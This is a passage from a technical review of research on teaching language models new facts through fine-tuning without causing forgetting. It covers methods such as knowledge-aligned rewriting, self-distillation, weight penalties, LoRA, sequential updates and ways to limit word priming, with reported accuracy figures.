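Leaving out the new facts altogether also does damage. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 16% to below 5%, while training on the full mixture left it near 14%.

Filtering is also harder with ordinary instruction data, where one long answer can contain many claims and only a few are new to the model. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, rewrite such answers so that they contain only what the model already knows, an approach they call knowledge-aligned supervised fine-tuning. Their main version, Recall Rewrite, works in four steps:

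1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it, and no more than two produce one that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5-mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

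The researchers applied this to 3,468 conversations and kept 79% of the factual claims for Qwen 3 4B. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

| | Qwen 3 4B: original answers | Qwen 3 4B: rewritten | OLMo 3 7B: original answers | OLMo 3 7B: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies refused | 4 | 252 | 3 | 120 |
| Claims supported, in the rest | 36.0% | 56.2% | 37.3% | 47.3% |
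| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 | 5,347 | 3,730 |

The models made fewer false claims but also about 30–50% fewer true ones. Qwen improved from 34.1 to 76.4 on the study's main score, but that score counts every refusal as fully correct. On a broader set of 500 subjects, Qwen refused 55 times, and the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%. Its average on four general benchmarks dropped by less than a point.

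Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the number of refusals fixed at 302. When Qwen was trained on only known claims, it refused to write 214 biographies. When half the claims were unknown, it refused 13, and its answers were no more accurate than when all the claims were unknown. Examples of refusing evidently teach a model little about when to refuse if its other examples contain claims it doesn't know. Kang and colleagues had found something similar when they labeled random questions "I don't know".

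These scores count any false claim, so they don't show whether the models forgot known facts. The method would also be unsuitable for updating a model, because a model with an outdated answer will fail the questions about the new one, and the procedure will then delete the correction.

### Learning new facts while holding other answers in place

When the model does need the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend *self-distillation*. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts, which teaches it the question format, and save a frozen copy as the "teacher". They then train on known and new facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions:

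$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}\right)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the correct answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and grows as the student gives less probability to tokens the teacher favors. The weight λ was 1. The temperature τ was 0.5, which sharpens both sets of probabilities before they are compared.

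The teacher doesn't know the new facts, so it may seem odd that the student can learn them. A simplified calculation shows why. For a single answer token at a temperature of 1, the loss is lowest when the student gives each token *y* the probability

$$p(y) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[y = a] + \lambda\,p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{1+\lambda}$$

where *a* is the taught answer and the first term in the numerator is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. With λ = 1, the taught answer settles at slightly over half of the probability, and the other tokens share the rest in the teacher's proportions. Half is enough for greedy decoding, and training no longer pushes the answer toward certainty.

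In the experiment, accuracy on held-out facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with about 15 for standard training, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Kaplan and colleagues compared this method with several that restrict the weights instead of the predictions, each at its best setting.

| Method | What it restricts | Held-out facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | Nothing | 78.0% | 94.6% |
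| Weight decay | Pulls all weights toward zero | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance | Pulls weights toward a saved copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | The same, but harder on weights that matter for known facts | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | Trains only small added matrices | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | Changes in predictions | 90.8% | 93.4% |

A stronger setting of elastic weight consolidation raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. According to the interference account, this is because a penalty on the weights discourages large changes in every direction, while the harm comes from changes that raise one answer's score while lowering another's. A penalty on predictions opposes those changes directly. In the experiment with invented towns, Kaplan and colleagues applied the prediction penalty to only the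 teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, and it worked about as well as the full version. Applying it to 76 random tokens did not reduce forgetting.

Self-distillation also helped in the two larger models, where held-out accuracy ended near 95%, compared with 85–86% for standard training. For a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally.

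| Method | Drop in held-out facts from the peak | Responses preferred to a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 7.4 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 1.7 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 0.9 points | 47.2% |

The factual test had 229 questions, so each answer counts for about 0.4 points. Preference scores vary by a point or two between identical runs, so self-distillation probably didn't improve the responses, but it didn't harm them either.

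A method that protects a model's existing factual knowledge may not protect its other abilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three small instruction-tuned models real new facts from biomedical articles and technical documents. Standard fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on five general benchmarks by an average of 28.1 points. Accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU questions barely changed, so most of the drop was not due to lost knowledge. The models had instead learned to give short answers like those in their training data, and on one instruction-following test the typical response shrank from 190 words to 20.

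A penalty much like Kaplan's, applied to the answers that stated the new facts, reduced the average loss only to 20.6 points. Shi and colleagues reduced it to 2.4 points by applying the penalty to different text. Before training, they had the original model answer 9,600 general instructions, and during training they penalized any departure from its predictions on those answers. The models still learned the new facts as well as with standard fine-tuning. The penalty seems to preserve the model's behavior on the kind of text it is applied to. That would explain why Kaplan's version, which included known facts in the same question format in every batch, preserved other known facts so well.

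The details of the penalty may matter too. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a KL penalty in the opposite direction did not reliably prevent forgetting when Qwen3-8B learned financial and scientific tasks. The penalty's weight ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, far below Kaplan's 1, but even in this range the higher weights could slow learning without restoring what the model had lost.

### Teaching facts one after another

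In all these experiments, the new facts arrived together. Real updates may arrive one at a time, so that each changes a model that earlier updates have already altered. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a sequence of twenty invented facts, most of which conflict with the model's pretrained knowledge. One is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The metal is imaginary, but the claim contradicts how metals behave.

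The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on one fact at a time with LoRA, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. They compared two kinds of training data. *Repeated statements* repeated one sentence per fact in two formats. *Varied examples* used 24 texts per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence in a practical situation, and a contrast with the common knowledge that the fact contradicts.

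After training the models on the twentieth fact, the researchers asked them about the first nineteen. The model trained on repeated statements answered 1% of the questions correctly, and the model trained on varied examples answered 46%. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

Part of the difference was present immediately after training, when a model that had learned a fact from repeated statements could often recite it but not apply it. Asked whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen, such a model might reply that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C without concluding that the container would melt. Accepting such replies as correct raised accuracy by 26–28 points for models trained on repeated statements and by 3–4 points for those trained on varied examples. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve results on the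 harder questions.

O'Neill and colleagues tested what keeps an earlier fact usable. They taught one fact in either style, then ten more in either style, and repeated this for 24 starting facts. The table shows accuracy on the first fact after the ten later ones were taught.

| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
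| First fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised accuracy by an average of 37.6 points. The style used to teach the first fact made no clear difference. So a developer can't protect a fact by teaching it well if later updates use a damaging method.

The researchers don't know how much of this comes from variety itself, since repeated statements also moved the weights further. Overlap between successive updates doesn't seem to be the main problem. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with a penalty that pushed each new LoRA update in a separate direction from earlier ones, and 44.4% without it. But the overlap was already close to zero, so the penalty had little to remove.

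They also tried distillation, but used it differently from Kaplan. Their teacher had the new fact in its prompt, and the student learned to give the same predictions without it. After twenty facts, accuracy on the earlier ones was 13% when the student trained on answers written by the teacher, and 27–31% when it trained on its own answers with the teacher's corrections. Direct training on varied examples did better, at 46%.

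The forgotten facts had not vanished completely. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact. With repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases across three runs. In the median case, 69% of the original rise in log-probability remained. Of the wrong answers in these cases, 68.8% contained material from a fact taught later, so newer facts seem to have crowded out older ones without erasing them. This is weaker evidence than the recovery experiments in OLMo, where *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reports that the model produced its old answers again, because a sentence can stay more probable than it was before training even if no question will bring it back.

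Training on varied examples did not prevent damage to the model's other abilities. After the model was trained on twenty facts, its average score on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%.

### Adding paraphrases or facts the model knows

Variety doesn't help in every setting. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between 1 and 3,000 new facts at once. For each new fact, they added up to ten paraphrases or up to ten HighlyKnown facts. They then re-sorted about 21,000 facts into knowledge categories and counted those that had moved to a lower one.

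| Added for each of 3,000 new facts | New facts learned | Facts that moved down |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 23.5% |
| Ten paraphrases | 99% | 25.3% |
| One known fact | 92% | 20.2% |
| Ten known facts | 48% | 14.9% |

Paraphrases helped the model learn but slightly increased the damage. This may differ from the result O'Neill's team found because they kept the number of training steps equal, whereas ten paraphrases per fact meant eleven times as much training here. Adding ten known facts per new one was associated with less damage, but the model also learned only half as many new facts, and Kaplan's freezing experiments suggest that learning fewer facts would reduce the damage by itself. With 500 new facts, nearly all of which the model learned, adding ten known facts per new one made the damage slightly worse. Adding ten paraphrases or ten known facts per new fact also lowered MMLU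 scores considerably.

Pletenev and colleagues noticed two other side effects. The original model declined to answer about 15% of the questions, but after training on ten or more new facts it almost never declined. Very small training sets could also make the model give the same few answers repeatedly. After learning ten facts, it gave half as many different answers as before, and it named the French town Alençon more than 9,000 times.

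In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) delay training on unknown facts until the model partly knows them. They trained Qwen2-7B on only the MaybeKnown facts, then reclassified the whole training set. About 19% of the WeaklyKnown facts and 3% of the Unknown ones had become MaybeKnown, although the model hadn't trained on them. In a second stage, they trained on all the facts that were now MaybeKnown, plus a fifth of the HighlyKnown facts as replay.

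Test accuracy rose from 29.9% to 33.0% after the first stage and 33.8% after the second. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts also rose between the stages, from 85.0% to 86.9%. The abstract's claim of 24% more knowledge refers to the 3,732 facts that the second stage added to the HighlyKnown category, which is 24% of the 15,533 added by the first. Further rounds brought no improvement. The method mainly strengthens facts that the model half knows, and is of little use for teaching it facts that have changed, such as who a company's chief executive is.

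### Stopping surprising words from spreading

Sun and colleagues tested two ways to keep a surprising word from leaking into other contexts. The first rewrites the training text with intermediate steps that lead up to the word, so that the surprise is spread over several tokens. On the 48 texts that had leaked most, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original statement.

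The second method changes the weight update instead of the text. It discards the largest 8% of the changes that training would make to the weights and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2, this cut the priming score by a median of 96% and left memorization largely intact. Discarding 4% had only a mild effect. Sun's team found the method by accident and can't explain why it works. It is nearly the reverse of RECT, the editing remedy that keeps the largest relative changes and drops the small ones. The two results may not conflict, because RECT's developers measured general abilities and Sun's team measured leakage. Neither result shows that discarding the largest changes would save held-out facts.

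### Which remedies work for contradictions?

Most of these remedies haven't been tested on facts that contradict what the model knows. Kaplan and colleagues tested freezing, self-distillation and every weight penalty on new facts, and the studies of LoRA and InstructReplay also used new facts. Li and colleagues used facts that the model partly knew. Sun's texts included falsehoods, but the published results don't separate them from the rest. Only O'Neill's team taught mostly conflicting facts, but it had no matching set of new facts that didn't conflict, so its results can't show whether contradictions need a different remedy. Researchers have often tested editing methods such as AlphaEdit by replacing facts with false ones, and these methods have the limits already described.

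The nearest test of distillation on contradictions used rules instead of facts. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) taught two models to do arithmetic in base nine and to use a compass rotated by 90 degrees, so that "down" on a grid meant "left". As in O'Neill's experiments, the teacher was a copy of the model with the correct solution in its prompt. On these contradictory tasks, students learned much more from answers the teacher had written than from their own corrected answers, and forgot almost the same amount either way. The choice mattered much less on ordinary tasks. Plain fine-tuning still taught the most on most tasks but did more harm to general abilities. O'Neill's team found that students' own corrected answers worked better, but it measured how well facts survived later training rather than how well the model first learned them.

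Kaplan's version may not carry over unchanged, because its penalty protects any answer to which the teacher gives a high probability, including the one the developer wants to replace. In the earlier example, the model gave a country's true capital a probability of 0.95 and the false one almost none. By the formula above, the false capital would end up at 0.50 and the true one at 0.48. For the small town whose county the model hadn't learned, the same formula would put the correct county at 0.51 and its nearest rival at only 0.10. At Kaplan's lower temperature, the false capital would be at about 0.63 and the true one at 0.37, so the model would still give the old answer in more than a third of sampled replies.

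A developer could lower λ, but that would weaken protection elsewhere. It might work better to apply the penalty only to text other than the answers that need replacing, as Shi and colleagues did with general instructions. If the fine-tuning examples teach a false capital, that text could be questions about the capitals of similar countries, where interference should do the most harm.
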